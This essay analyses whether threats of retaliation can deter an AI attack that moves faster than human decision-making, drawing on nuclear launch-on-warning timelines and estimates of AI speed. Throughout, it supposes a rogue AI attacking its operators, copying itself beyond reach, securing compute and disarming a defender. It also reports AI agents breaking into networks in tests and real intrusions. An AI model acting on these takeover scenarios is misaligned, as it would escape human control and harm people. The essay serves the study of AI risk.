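# Human decision time and deterrence against a machine-speed AI attack

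## What a threat of retaliation requires, and where time enters

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. In its best-known form, deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to retaliate by destroying something the attacker values, even if it cannot stop the attack itself. Nuclear-armed states have relied on such threats since the early Cold War.

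Researchers have begun to ask whether such a threat could also deter an advanced AI system. The attacker might be a state that uses AI as a weapon, or a rogue AI acting against its operators' wishes and outside their control. In either case, software can act in fractions of a second, while the people who would have to order retaliation usually need minutes or more. If the attack takes away their means of retaliating before they decide, they cannot carry out the threat, so it is unlikely to deter an attacker that can foresee this.

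### Striking second

The worry is much older than AI. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the assumption, shared by most Western commentators in the late 1950s, that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. He responded to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had claimed that a Russia with ten thousand missiles would still be mad to attack an America with ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere's claim holds only if the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the Americans spread the bombers over ten sites in extremely strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

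A disarming strike is an attack meant to remove the victim's ability to retaliate, and a second strike is retaliation after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter argued that only the ability to strike second deters, and that the number of weapons a country has before a war is a poor measure of that ability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 commentary on his article, described second-strike ability in terms of what a country would have left after the first blow.

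Having something left is still not enough. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost, without too many false alarms and accidents.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its leaders must make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past active defences such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
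6. It must destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A force that fails at any one of these hurdles fails altogether. If it has an independent 90% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, it clears all five only about 59% of the time. The attacker can also look for the hurdle where the force is weakest and choose when to attack. Wohlstetter used missile submarines to show how uneven a force can be. They hide well, so they do well at the second hurdle, but he expected severe problems at the third because an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres. The third hurdle looks like the obvious target for an attacker whose main strength is in computer networks.

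### The response chain and the time condition

Between the first sign of an attack and completed retaliation, people and machines have to go through a series of steps, here called the response chain. They detect the attack, assess what it is and who is behind it, decide what to do, transmit the order and execute it. Each step takes time, and retaliation under attack works only if the whole chain finishes before the victim loses the means to carry it out. Written out:

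detect + assess + decide + transmit + execute < T

T is the time from the first sign that people could have detected to the loss of the means of retaliation. An attacker may have spent weeks getting into the defender's networks, but those weeks don't count toward T if there was nothing to detect. T ends as soon as the defender loses any part that retaliation requires. For example, if nobody can send the missiles an order, T has ended even if they are undamaged in their silos.

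The decision window is the part of T left for human deliberation after the other steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that T is 20 minutes and the other steps take 14, which leaves leaders 6 minutes to decide. If a faster attack cuts T to 12 minutes, no time is left to decide, however decisive the leaders are. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes the same point with a car. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to press them.

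The decision is also hard to speed up. Wohlstetter noticed that deciding to fire a missile would take longer than deciding to send bombers, because bombers can turn back and missiles cannot. Under the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, bombers took off on an ambiguous warning and returned to base unless they received an order to continue, which postponed the final commitment. With a missile, leaders have to wait for much clearer evidence before they act. He also warned that less time for the decision means a higher risk of starting a war by accident, so a defender who decides faster in order to deter a deliberate attack increases that risk.

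A defender can address an attacker's doubts about retaliation in two ways. It can respond before losing its force, as in launch on warning, where it fires missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. Or it can keep a survivable force, one that an attacker cannot reliably destroy or cut off, and ride out the attack before responding.

### A simple model of the attacker's choice

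A small model shows how these two ways trade off. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for an AI attack. Let r be the chance that retaliation actually happens:

r = w × [s + (1 − s) × q]

Here w is the defender's willingness to retaliate, s is the chance that enough of the force survives, and q is the chance of responding before losing the force. Speed matters only if too little of the force would survive, which has probability 1 − s, because the defender's ability to retaliate then depends on q.

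Now give the attacker a gain G from an attack that goes unanswered and a loss L from one that gets an answer. Its expected result from attacking is (1 − r) × G − r × L. This falls below zero, and the threat deters, when

r > G / (G + L)

Strategists have long reasoned this way. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, built an early expected-value model of deterrence at RAND. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same break-even condition for a nuclear first strike and adds a term for the cost of mounting the strike.

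Suppose G equals L, so that r must exceed 0.5, and w is 0.9. If nothing survives a disarming strike (s = 0), q must exceed about 0.56, which means the defender has to act in time more often than not. If s is 0.6, r is already 0.54 with q at zero, and the defender can take as long as it likes. In either case, r cannot exceed w, the defender's willingness to retaliate. If w is below 0.5, no amount of speed or survivability would be enough, and leaders might hesitate when they are unsure who attacked them.

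Deterrence depends on the values the attacker believes. A reserve the attacker has never heard of does not deter an attack, though it may be very useful after one.

The model also leaves out that an attacker can lose by holding back. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders who feared an American attack, or defeat in a smaller war, might have thought it safer to strike first. An AI could be in a similar position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects humans to shut it down. If the attacker expects to lose N by waiting, r has to exceed (G + N) / (G + L). The table gives the q that the defender then needs when G = L and w = 0.9.

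| Chance that enough force survives (s) | q needed if waiting costs nothing | q needed if waiting costs half of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A force that was enough to deter a contented attacker (s = 0.6) is not enough to deter a frightened one. If waiting would harm the attacker as much as retaliation would, the threshold rises to 1 and no uncertain threat can deter. Tan finds a similar result in a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. If a catastrophe would hit both players equally no matter who caused it, its size does not affect when they choose to move. Threatening to destroy an AI that already expects destruction is therefore a weak deterrent, even if the defender can carry out the threat in seconds.

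### Bargaining between humans and AIs

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to examine whether a conflict between humans and AIs would lead to an attack. He draws the model from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Goldstein considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power, meaning that they are capable of things like cyberattacks, bioterrorism and drone attacks but could still lose. He thinks the model would stop applying if AIs were vastly stronger than us, much as it does not apply to people who step on anthills.

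In the model, two parties divide a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot and gives the rest to the winner. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each. Any split that gives both more than 40% is therefore better for both than fighting, which is why most conflicts do not end in war.

Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to such a deal would be especially large between humans and AIs. The sides may disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars to learn from. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain while AI is getting stronger. They may also lack the shared conventions that limit wars, such as sparing civilians, because an AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return.

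All of this assumes an opponent that responds to the threat of losses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same assumption about states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It says deterrence between them requires clear red lines that each side can monitor, the ability and the will to carry out a large enough threat, and a party that weighs losses and gains as expected. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) disputes that a rogue AI would meet the last requirement, because a highly capable one is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work on states. It adds that once such an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power, even physical force may lose its effect.

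This objection seems to confuse having something to lose with being within the defender's reach. A system that works to preserve itself does have something to lose, and in that respect it is a better target for threats than one that does not care. But copying takes away the defender's ability to reach it, which makes L small in the model. L would also be small for an AI with no stake in its own survival or in anything else that people can damage, and better targeting would not help there. In both cases a faster response chain would achieve very little.

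### Two kinds of speed

People who worry that AI is "too fast" may mean that an AI acts quickly once it has decided to do something, or that its capabilities grow quickly from month to month. AI Impacts lists these as separate versions of the argument from speed. An AI can be fast in one sense without being fast in the other. One whose abilities have not changed in a year could still remove all the data from a network in seconds, while one that doubled its abilities last month might still need weeks to prepare a physical attack.

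Of the kinds of speed, Goldstein focuses mostly on growth. He gives three reasons to expect it: more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may help to build better AIs. Such growth is a problem because the side that is falling behind can see that any deal it makes now will get worse later. Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and lead to war.

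A simple example shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose humans and an AI bargain in two rounds, each over a pot worth 1. War in the first round settles who gets both pots and destroys 20% of each. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now, but only 10% in the second round. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, they can get at most the entire first pot plus 0.28 of the second, because the AI could by then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting. That totals 1.28, so humans do better by fighting now even if the AI offers them the whole first pot. If their chance of winning fell only to 60%, waiting could be worth as much as 1.68, and there would be room for a deal.

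None of this depends on how many minutes a president has to decide. Growth affects the response chain more slowly, because a force that could survive an attack by last year's AI may not survive one by this year's, and the defender's estimates of s and T go out of date.

Goldstein mentions that AIs may decide within nanoseconds, which makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, and that humans under pressure to keep up will make more mistakes. But within the bargaining literature, Fearon's analysis of first-strike advantages fits fast action best, though these advantages are not among Goldstein's three main causes of war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not build trust, as they might between traders, because whoever is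 betrayed once may be dead.

In his formula, side A wins with probability pf if it attacks first and ps if it has to defend, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. A stable peace is possible only if pf − ps is smaller than cA + cB. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it goes first and 40% when it goes second, and that war costs each side 0.1. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.6 of what is in dispute, and B only if A gets no more than 0.5, so no split satisfies both. If A's chances were 55% and 45% instead, both sides would accept any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55.

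An AI that can disarm its opponent before anyone reacts has a greater advantage in moving first. The same may be true for humans, who may then decide to move first themselves. Speed could also help the defender. As an objection to its own argument, AI Impacts notes that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. That would shorten every step of the response that people are willing to hand over to machines, but it would shorten the decision itself less, as long as people insist on making it.

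## How nuclear launch on warning fits into thirty minutes

The United States already has a response chain that includes a human decision and has a deadline. It keeps about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed underground silos, which a missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach. For the president to launch them before Russian warheads arrive, the chain has to finish within those 30 minutes. No country has launched on warning of a real attack, so the published times come from exercises, technical data and the recollections of people who worked in the system.

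### Blair's timeline

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman ICBM launch officer in the early 1970s, later became one of the best-informed critics of launch on warning. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) begins his timeline with the launch of a Russian missile.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines | Detect |
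| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Assess |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and call any advisers they can reach | Assess |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president | Assess |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight and warning teams confirm the attack | Assess |
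| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decide |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | Transmit |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles | Execute |
| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos | Execute |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |

The schedule has almost no slack. The last American missile leaves at minute 27, the earliest a Russian warhead might land. Even if the warheads take the full 30 minutes, a delay of more than three minutes at any step would leave some American missiles in the ground when the warheads arrive.

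Such a delay could easily happen before the president knows anything. Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, for *All the King's Weapons*. They described a formal process in which staff add more and more senior people to a call, including the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip most of this and call the president immediately. In a smaller or more ambiguous attack, notification could take longer than the five minutes Blair allows for it.

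Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always nearby carries a book of prepared options, and advisers on the call speak if the president asks them to. If none of the options fits, planners can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, but lawyers must still review it. A large new plan would take longer than the crisis allows. The president then tells the Pentagon's command centre which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a code. Staff turn the order into a message of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could send it within one minute, compared with two and a half in Blair's schedule.

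Other American weapons would launch much later. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing at 35 to 40 minutes and bombers reach their firing points after 8 to 12 hours. Unlike the silo missiles, submarines at sea do not have to fire before the incoming warheads land. But all of these forces need an order. The president must give it and the communications system must transmit it before the warheads land, unless someone with the authority to retaliate survives and can still reach the crews.

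### Why estimates of the president's time range from two minutes to twelve

Blair's 2019 schedule gives the president seven minutes to deliberate. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), leaves "at best 2-3 minutes". An earlier timeline by Lewis and Dave Schmerler left four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016). The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than 10 minutes, and Andrew Brown, also writing for NTI, cites a maximum of 12. Blair had earlier given at most 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017), and six or less in some high-threat situations in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018).

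All of these estimates start from a flight time of roughly 30 minutes, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as deciding. The Congressional Research Service figure of "less than 10" minutes covers absorbing the information, reviewing the options and making the decision. Blair's schedule is consistent with that figure, since it allows up to eight minutes for these steps, from minute 9, when the briefing starts, to minute 17. Lewis counts only the time left to weigh options after people have established that an attack is under way and checked for a false alarm. A president who insists on radar confirmation should expect something like Lewis's lower figure, because if the radars do not confirm the attack until minute 15, Blair's schedule leaves two minutes before the order has to go out.

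The president's decision time also depends on how long a launch takes. The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified records, published two older estimates. A 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, estimated that the missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes from decision to launch, with 4 to decode and transmit messages and 11 for the crews to carry out the order. If the briefing ends at minute 10 and the first warhead lands at minute 27, the president has 10 minutes to decide by RAND's estimate and 2 by McDonnell Douglas's. Blair told the Archive that the 11-minute figure was out of date by the time he was a launch officer, and that the crews needed three minutes at most.

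### What an instant decision would save

If the president decided the moment the briefing ended, removing the seven minutes of deliberation from Blair's schedule would move the launches from minutes 22–27 to minutes 15–20. An attack that destroyed or cut off the missiles in less than 15 minutes would still prevent the launches, including an AI attack that cut the line between the president and the launch crews.

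Even this sum is optimistic, because the seven minutes of deliberation overlap with the radar confirmation. Satellites detect heat and radars detect the missiles themselves, so the same fault is unlikely to fool both. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes rules from 2011 under which warning of an attack on North America relies on both kinds of sensor. A president who decides at minute 10 may have to do so without radar confirmation. One who waits for it at minute 15 and then decides instantly saves only two minutes, and the missiles leave between minutes 20 and 25.

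Missiles from nearby submarines can arrive sooner, with a flight time of about 15 minutes according to both Blair and the Congressional Research Service. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) gives more detailed figures for two Soviet submarine missiles.

| Missile and path | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| SS-N-18, shortest range on a near-normal path | 2,700–3,000 km | 13–15 minutes |
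| SS-N-8, shortest normal range | 2,300 km | about 13 minutes |
| SS-N-8, theoretical depressed path | 1,850 km | over 9 minutes |

A depressed trajectory is a lower, flatter path that gets a missile to its target faster. The CIA doubted that Soviet missiles could fly one. Their guidance systems sighted a star during flight, which took time, and their warheads were not built for the extra heat of a shallow descent. The agency simulated one warhead and found that its interior would warm by about 57 degrees Celsius on a very shallow path, compared with about 1 degree on a normal one. It also had no evidence that the Soviets had tested such flights.

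Ten years later, Gronlund and Wright (1992) were less reassuring in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*. They calculated flight times, heating and loss of accuracy, and concluded that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles could attack bomber bases on depressed trajectories from up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly 3,000 km. Hitting hardened targets such as silos would need a warhead that could steer during its descent.

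But the launch process fails if any part of it fails, and command centres are easier to destroy than silos. On Blair's schedule, a missile with a nine-minute flight would land just after the president heard about the attack. Even one that took 13 minutes would land before the first American missile left its silo.

If staff hurried and reached the president at minute 4, gave a 30-second briefing (which Blair says can happen) and got an instant answer, the order might begin to go out at about minute 5. Blair wrote in 2018 that as many as 400 missiles could launch less than five minutes after the order, so all of them might be in the air by minute 10. That would be before incoming missiles with a 13-minute flight landed, but possibly just after those with a 9-minute flight did. The president would have to be awake and within reach, have no questions and be willing to start a nuclear war without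 waiting for the radars.

The attacker has timing problems too. The CIA estimated that a Soviet submarine with 12 missiles needed four to five minutes to fire them all, so the last would land well after the first. Firing a few missiles from each of several submarines would shorten the attack, but the Americans would be more likely to notice the extra submarines approaching the coast. The United States also keeps a command aircraft, ready to take off within minutes, that could take over from the Pentagon's command centre. The aircraft can help send a launch order, but someone with the authority to give the order still has to be alive and reachable.

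In one scenario that Pentagon analysts studied in 1981, American forces were already on high alert, and attacks on the communications system began 3.5 minutes after the first submarine-launched missile broke the surface. They concluded that no combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The 3.5 minutes is much shorter than any flight time in the CIA's memorandum, and the Archive's summary does not explain the difference. If the true figure were 9 or 13 minutes, the analysts' conclusion would be less certain, but Blair's ordinary schedule would still be too slow.

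### From hours to minutes

In the 1950s the main threat came from bombers, which take around eight hours to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A National Security Council planning group wrote in 1960 that a line of radars in the far north would give leaders "adequate time" to respond to a bomber attack. The group was much less comfortable with ICBMs, because the radars then under construction could not detect a missile until it was well on its way and would give at most 15 minutes' warning.

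From the early 1970s, satellites recovered much of the lost time by detecting missiles soon after launch, which extended the warning of an ICBM attack to nearly 30 minutes. They could not give as much warning of a submarine-launched missile, whose total flight time could be 15 minutes or less.

Soviet leaders had a similar problem after NATO began to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. If we ignore the curve of the Earth and the time the engines burn, a missile on its most efficient path takes √(2R/g) to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 km, which gives a flight time of about 10 minutes. The formula gives times up to two minutes shorter than the CIA's figures for submarine missiles, so a reasonable estimate is 10 to 12 minutes at full range and less for closer targets.

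American officials considered launch on warning before they had the equipment for it. In 1958 Robert Fearey, a State Department official, thought the United States might have time to consult Britain before retaliating if sensors had detected an attack but no weapons had landed yet. In June 1959 the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before the Soviets destroyed them.

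The first liquid-fuelled ICBMs were poorly suited to launch on warning because they took up to 15 minutes to launch, which would have used up all of the radar warning (Burr, 2001, *Launch on Warning*). The solid-fuelled Minuteman removed that obstacle. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told President Kennedy that the first 20 Minutemen would be able to launch within 30 seconds once on normal alert.

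Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, seems to have held conflicting views on launch on warning. In 1961 he told a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch many of the missiles and all the bombers on alert. But when a general used launch on warning to argue for new satellites, McNamara was furious, according to a witness. He said the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive.

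In 1968 the Air Force's Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to stop American missiles from taking off. Its planners thought firing on warning was the best military answer but politically unacceptable. Crews seem to have practiced launch on warning before it was formal policy. Blair remembered rehearsing it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, but the first launch-under-attack option entered the US nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. The option used only Minuteman missiles at first, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles during the 1980s.

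Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the government. Paul Nitze, a hawkish member of the American team at the arms talks with the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Gerard Smith, who led the team, worried about firing missiles based on fallible sensors. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but argued that he should not have to.

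In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, criticized the new option on practical grounds. He doubted that the warning system could show whether the ICBMs were under attack. He also argued that many of the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied, and that their explosions could destroy other American warheads arriving a few minutes later. He recommended cancelling the option, but his memo probably went no further than his boss.

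### The premium on haste

Many of these critics worried about launching by mistake. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling described a danger that exists even if the sensors work perfectly. When weapons are much more effective if used first, two countries are in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, and each is more afraid because it knows the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called the advantage of acting quickly a "premium on haste." The term covers fast retaliation as well as striking first, because both reward a country for acting before it knows enough.

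Suppose a country would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did, because the enemy would then destroy most of its missiles on the ground. If the country thinks the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so striking first looks better once p is above 60%. Now suppose both sides' missiles would survive an attack, and striking first would only reduce the loss to 95. The country should then wait unless it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. A country with vulnerable missiles might strike in a bad crisis, so a rival that knows this has to raise its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

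K. Wayne Smith, who worked on the National Security Council staff in the early 1970s, also thought that launch on warning could encourage either side to act too hastily in a crisis. Once both sides have fast missiles, each has to worry about how quickly the other might fire. During the Carter administration, the State Department reported that up to 70% of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

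Defenders of the prompt option reply that it takes away the attacker's reason to strike first, because the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. Harold Brown, who later put the option into the war plan as Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on clear warning would make an attack on the Minutemen risky and unattractive. He conceded that the tactic might fail, but an attacker would have to be confident that it would. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow uncertain for the same reason. Under Ronald Reagan, official policy was to avoid relying irrevocably on launch on warning while leaving Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do.

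Making missiles slower to launch could also create a race to put them back on alert. Andrew Brown describes proposals to remove parts from missiles or cover their silos with soil so that nobody could fire them quickly. The Obama administration rejected lower alert rates in 2010 because an adversary might attack in a crisis before the United States had finished putting its forces back on alert. This is a good objection to slowing the launch of vulnerable missiles, but it is much weaker for missiles that can survive an attack and so do not need to be returned to alert quickly.

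How much the prompt option adds to deterrence depends on what else would survive. In the model from the previous section, suppose that willingness, w, is 0.9 and the prompt option's chance of working, q, is 0.5. If nothing else would survive, the option raises the chance of retaliation, r, from 0 to 0.45. If there is already a 90% chance that enough of the force survives, for example on submarines, it raises r only from 0.81 to about 0.86. Having submarines that would survive does not reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm in the same way. Launch on warning is therefore easiest to justify for a country that, unlike the United States, has no other force that would survive.

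The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed response while an attack was still under way. The proposal is meant to reduce both the risk of retaliating against a false warning and the risk of failing to respond to a real attack.

Supporters of the present system point out that the president can already wait, and the Institute for Defense Analyses notes that a president can always keep gathering information. In practice, the process may press the president to launch quickly. Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military never accepted this in its operations and built procedures that strongly favoured launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair called this "jamming" the president. In 2013 the Obama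 administration told the Pentagon to seek ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the capability. Five years later, Blair reported that exercises still put the president under the same pressure.

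## How quickly an AI could disarm its opponents

A country under missile attack can use the missile's flight time to estimate how long it has to respond. There is no equivalent figure for an AI attack, whose length depends on how fast the AI can think, act through computer networks, and get physical objects where it needs them. People who describe AI as operating at "machine speed" often take the speed of one of these and apply it to the others.

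### Thinking

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch starts from the hardware. Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. If digital minds eventually ran that much faster than ours, one calendar year would hold 10 million years of their thinking, and people would look to them as still as plants or rocks. To give listeners a feel for this, Critch plays a slow-motion video of people at a train station, which he says slows them down by only about 100 times. (One reader calculated from the frame rates that the real factor was 26. The people hardly move even so.)

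Critch tried the argument on around 30 people and showed the video to about half of them. Those who watched it seemed to spend much longer thinking of their own ways things could go wrong. Whether they reach the right answer depends partly on the figure of 10 million.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from early 2024, explains why that figure is misleading. The chips that run AI models tick about once per nanosecond, but they finish nothing useful in one tick. Reading from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its full capacity. A typical large model has around 100 layers and does at least two multiplications in each, one after another, to produce a single token (a word or part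 of a word). That gives

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

or 50 tokens per second. In the discussion below the essay, one participant equated this to about 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a fast typist. The advantage has shrunk from 10 million to about 20. Extra chips let a model handle many more conversations at once, but it is much harder to speed up a single line of thought, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

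An engineer who works on AI chips replied that much faster hardware is physically possible. If every connection in the model had its own circuit, the model might run about a million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimated that running GPT-3.5 this way would take about 310,000 times the usual chip area. The essay's defender doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough, and the engineer proposed splitting it into thousands of chips joined by optical links. Both accepted that nobody had built such a machine. The engineer also thought it would be a poor investment, since the same silicon would earn more running slower models in parallel.

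If the engineer is right, how fast an attacking AI could think depends on who the attacker is. A government could pay for special hardware, but a rogue AI that escaped onto ordinary servers could think only as fast as those servers could run it.

Ordinary hardware has become faster since 2024, but by far less than a factor of a million. In mid-2026 the *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report* measured several small and mid-sized models at about 190 to 575 tokens per second, with whole answers taking about two seconds. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, measured 480 and 525 tokens per second from models on specialised chips. Larger models tend to be slower. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro produces about 78 tokens per second. At 525 tokens per second, a model writes about 220,000 tokens in seven minutes, roughly the length of a novel.

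These models react more slowly than people. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay on robotics and AI, notes that a chatbot takes about half a second to begin its reply, so it can react only once or twice a second. People adjust their hands and feet about ten times a second. Digital Applied found that when a model reasons before it answers, the initial wait is 5 to 30 times as long, which would turn half a second into as much as 15 seconds. This delay would be a real handicap in a physical fight, but it makes little difference against a government that needs several minutes to decide. An AI that expects to need faster reactions can also write an ordinary program in advance to supply them.

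A model that writes quickly doesn't necessarily think well, so it also helps to measure how long it takes to finish a difficult job. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a software-analysis problem in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. A human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, according to Digital Today. That makes the model about 70 times faster on this one task. Its speed only helps on problems it can solve, and it succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest set.

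The table applies these factors to the seven minutes that Blair's timeline gives the president to deliberate.

| AI's speed relative to a person | Basis | What seven minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | Writing speed of a large model, early 2024 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 70 times | GPT-5.5 on one problem, April 2026 | About 8 hours |
| 100 times | Critch's description of the video | 11 hours 40 minutes |
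| 1 million times | Hypothetical chips with a circuit for every connection | 13 years |
| 10 million times | Transistors compared with brain cells | 133 years |

A reasonable round estimate is that current models work 100 times as fast as people on tasks they do well. At that speed, an AI could do the equivalent of nearly 12 hours of human thinking during the president's seven minutes of deliberation. If it ran 1,000 copies of itself, together they could do almost six years of full-time human work in that time, and each could prepare for a different decision the president might make.

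A faster AI may still lack the facts it needs. If the president's conversation is truly private, the AI has to spend its 12 hours guessing. But its speed still matters. One critic of Critch's argument went too far in claiming that being 100 times faster is useless against people who meet offline, with no electronics in the room. In reply, another participant described a war in which one country can act on only four days a year but has a perfectly secure meeting room. The room would do little to offset that country's disadvantage.

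### Acting through networks

The Slammer worm began spreading across the internet in January 2003, shortly before 12:30 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, or about 130-fold per minute, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They concluded that it spread too fast for any human response. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it still disrupted banks, transport and government offices.

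Slammer involved no AI. Its author decided beforehand what the worm would do, and it did the same thing to every machine it reached. An attacker trying to disarm a country has a harder job, because it has to get into particular, guarded machines. Companies that investigate break-ins have timed intrusions that are closer to this.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, tracks "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another on the same network. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The company's first published average, in 2018, was 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*. In September 2026 CrowdStrike's chief executive said that even the 27-second case had been "human speed with better tools", and the company is now moving away from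 the measure because AI agents make this interval so short.

Columbus also gives timings for the agents. They issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. In July an agent completed an attack on a decoy system run by Amazon in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and could respond to what it found in less than half a second. During a real break-in at an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after the network blocked its first attempt.

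Coordinated campaigns against whole organisations have taken longer. Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under 10 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). Microsoft found in October that AI had cut some steps after a break-in from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

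These numbers come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and the most quotable ones describe the fastest cases. Amazon also built its decoy to attract attackers, so attacks on it are a poor guide to how long an AI would need in a military network. AISI's tests are more informative because the institute tried to build a network that would be hard to break into.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it. The models received a goal, administrative control of the company's research systems, and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s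 hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
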